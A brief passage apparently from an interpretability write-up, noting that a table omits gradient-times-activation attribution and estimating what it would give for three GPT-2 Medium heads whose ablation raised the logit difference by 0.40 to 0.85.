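The table leaves out gradient times activation, which directly estimates the effect of zero ablation. Calculating it for the three GPT-2 Medium heads would take only one backward pass per prompt. Removing these heads raised the logit difference by 0.40 to 0.85, so if the linear estimate were accurate, their combined score for that difference would be between about −0.40 and −0.85.
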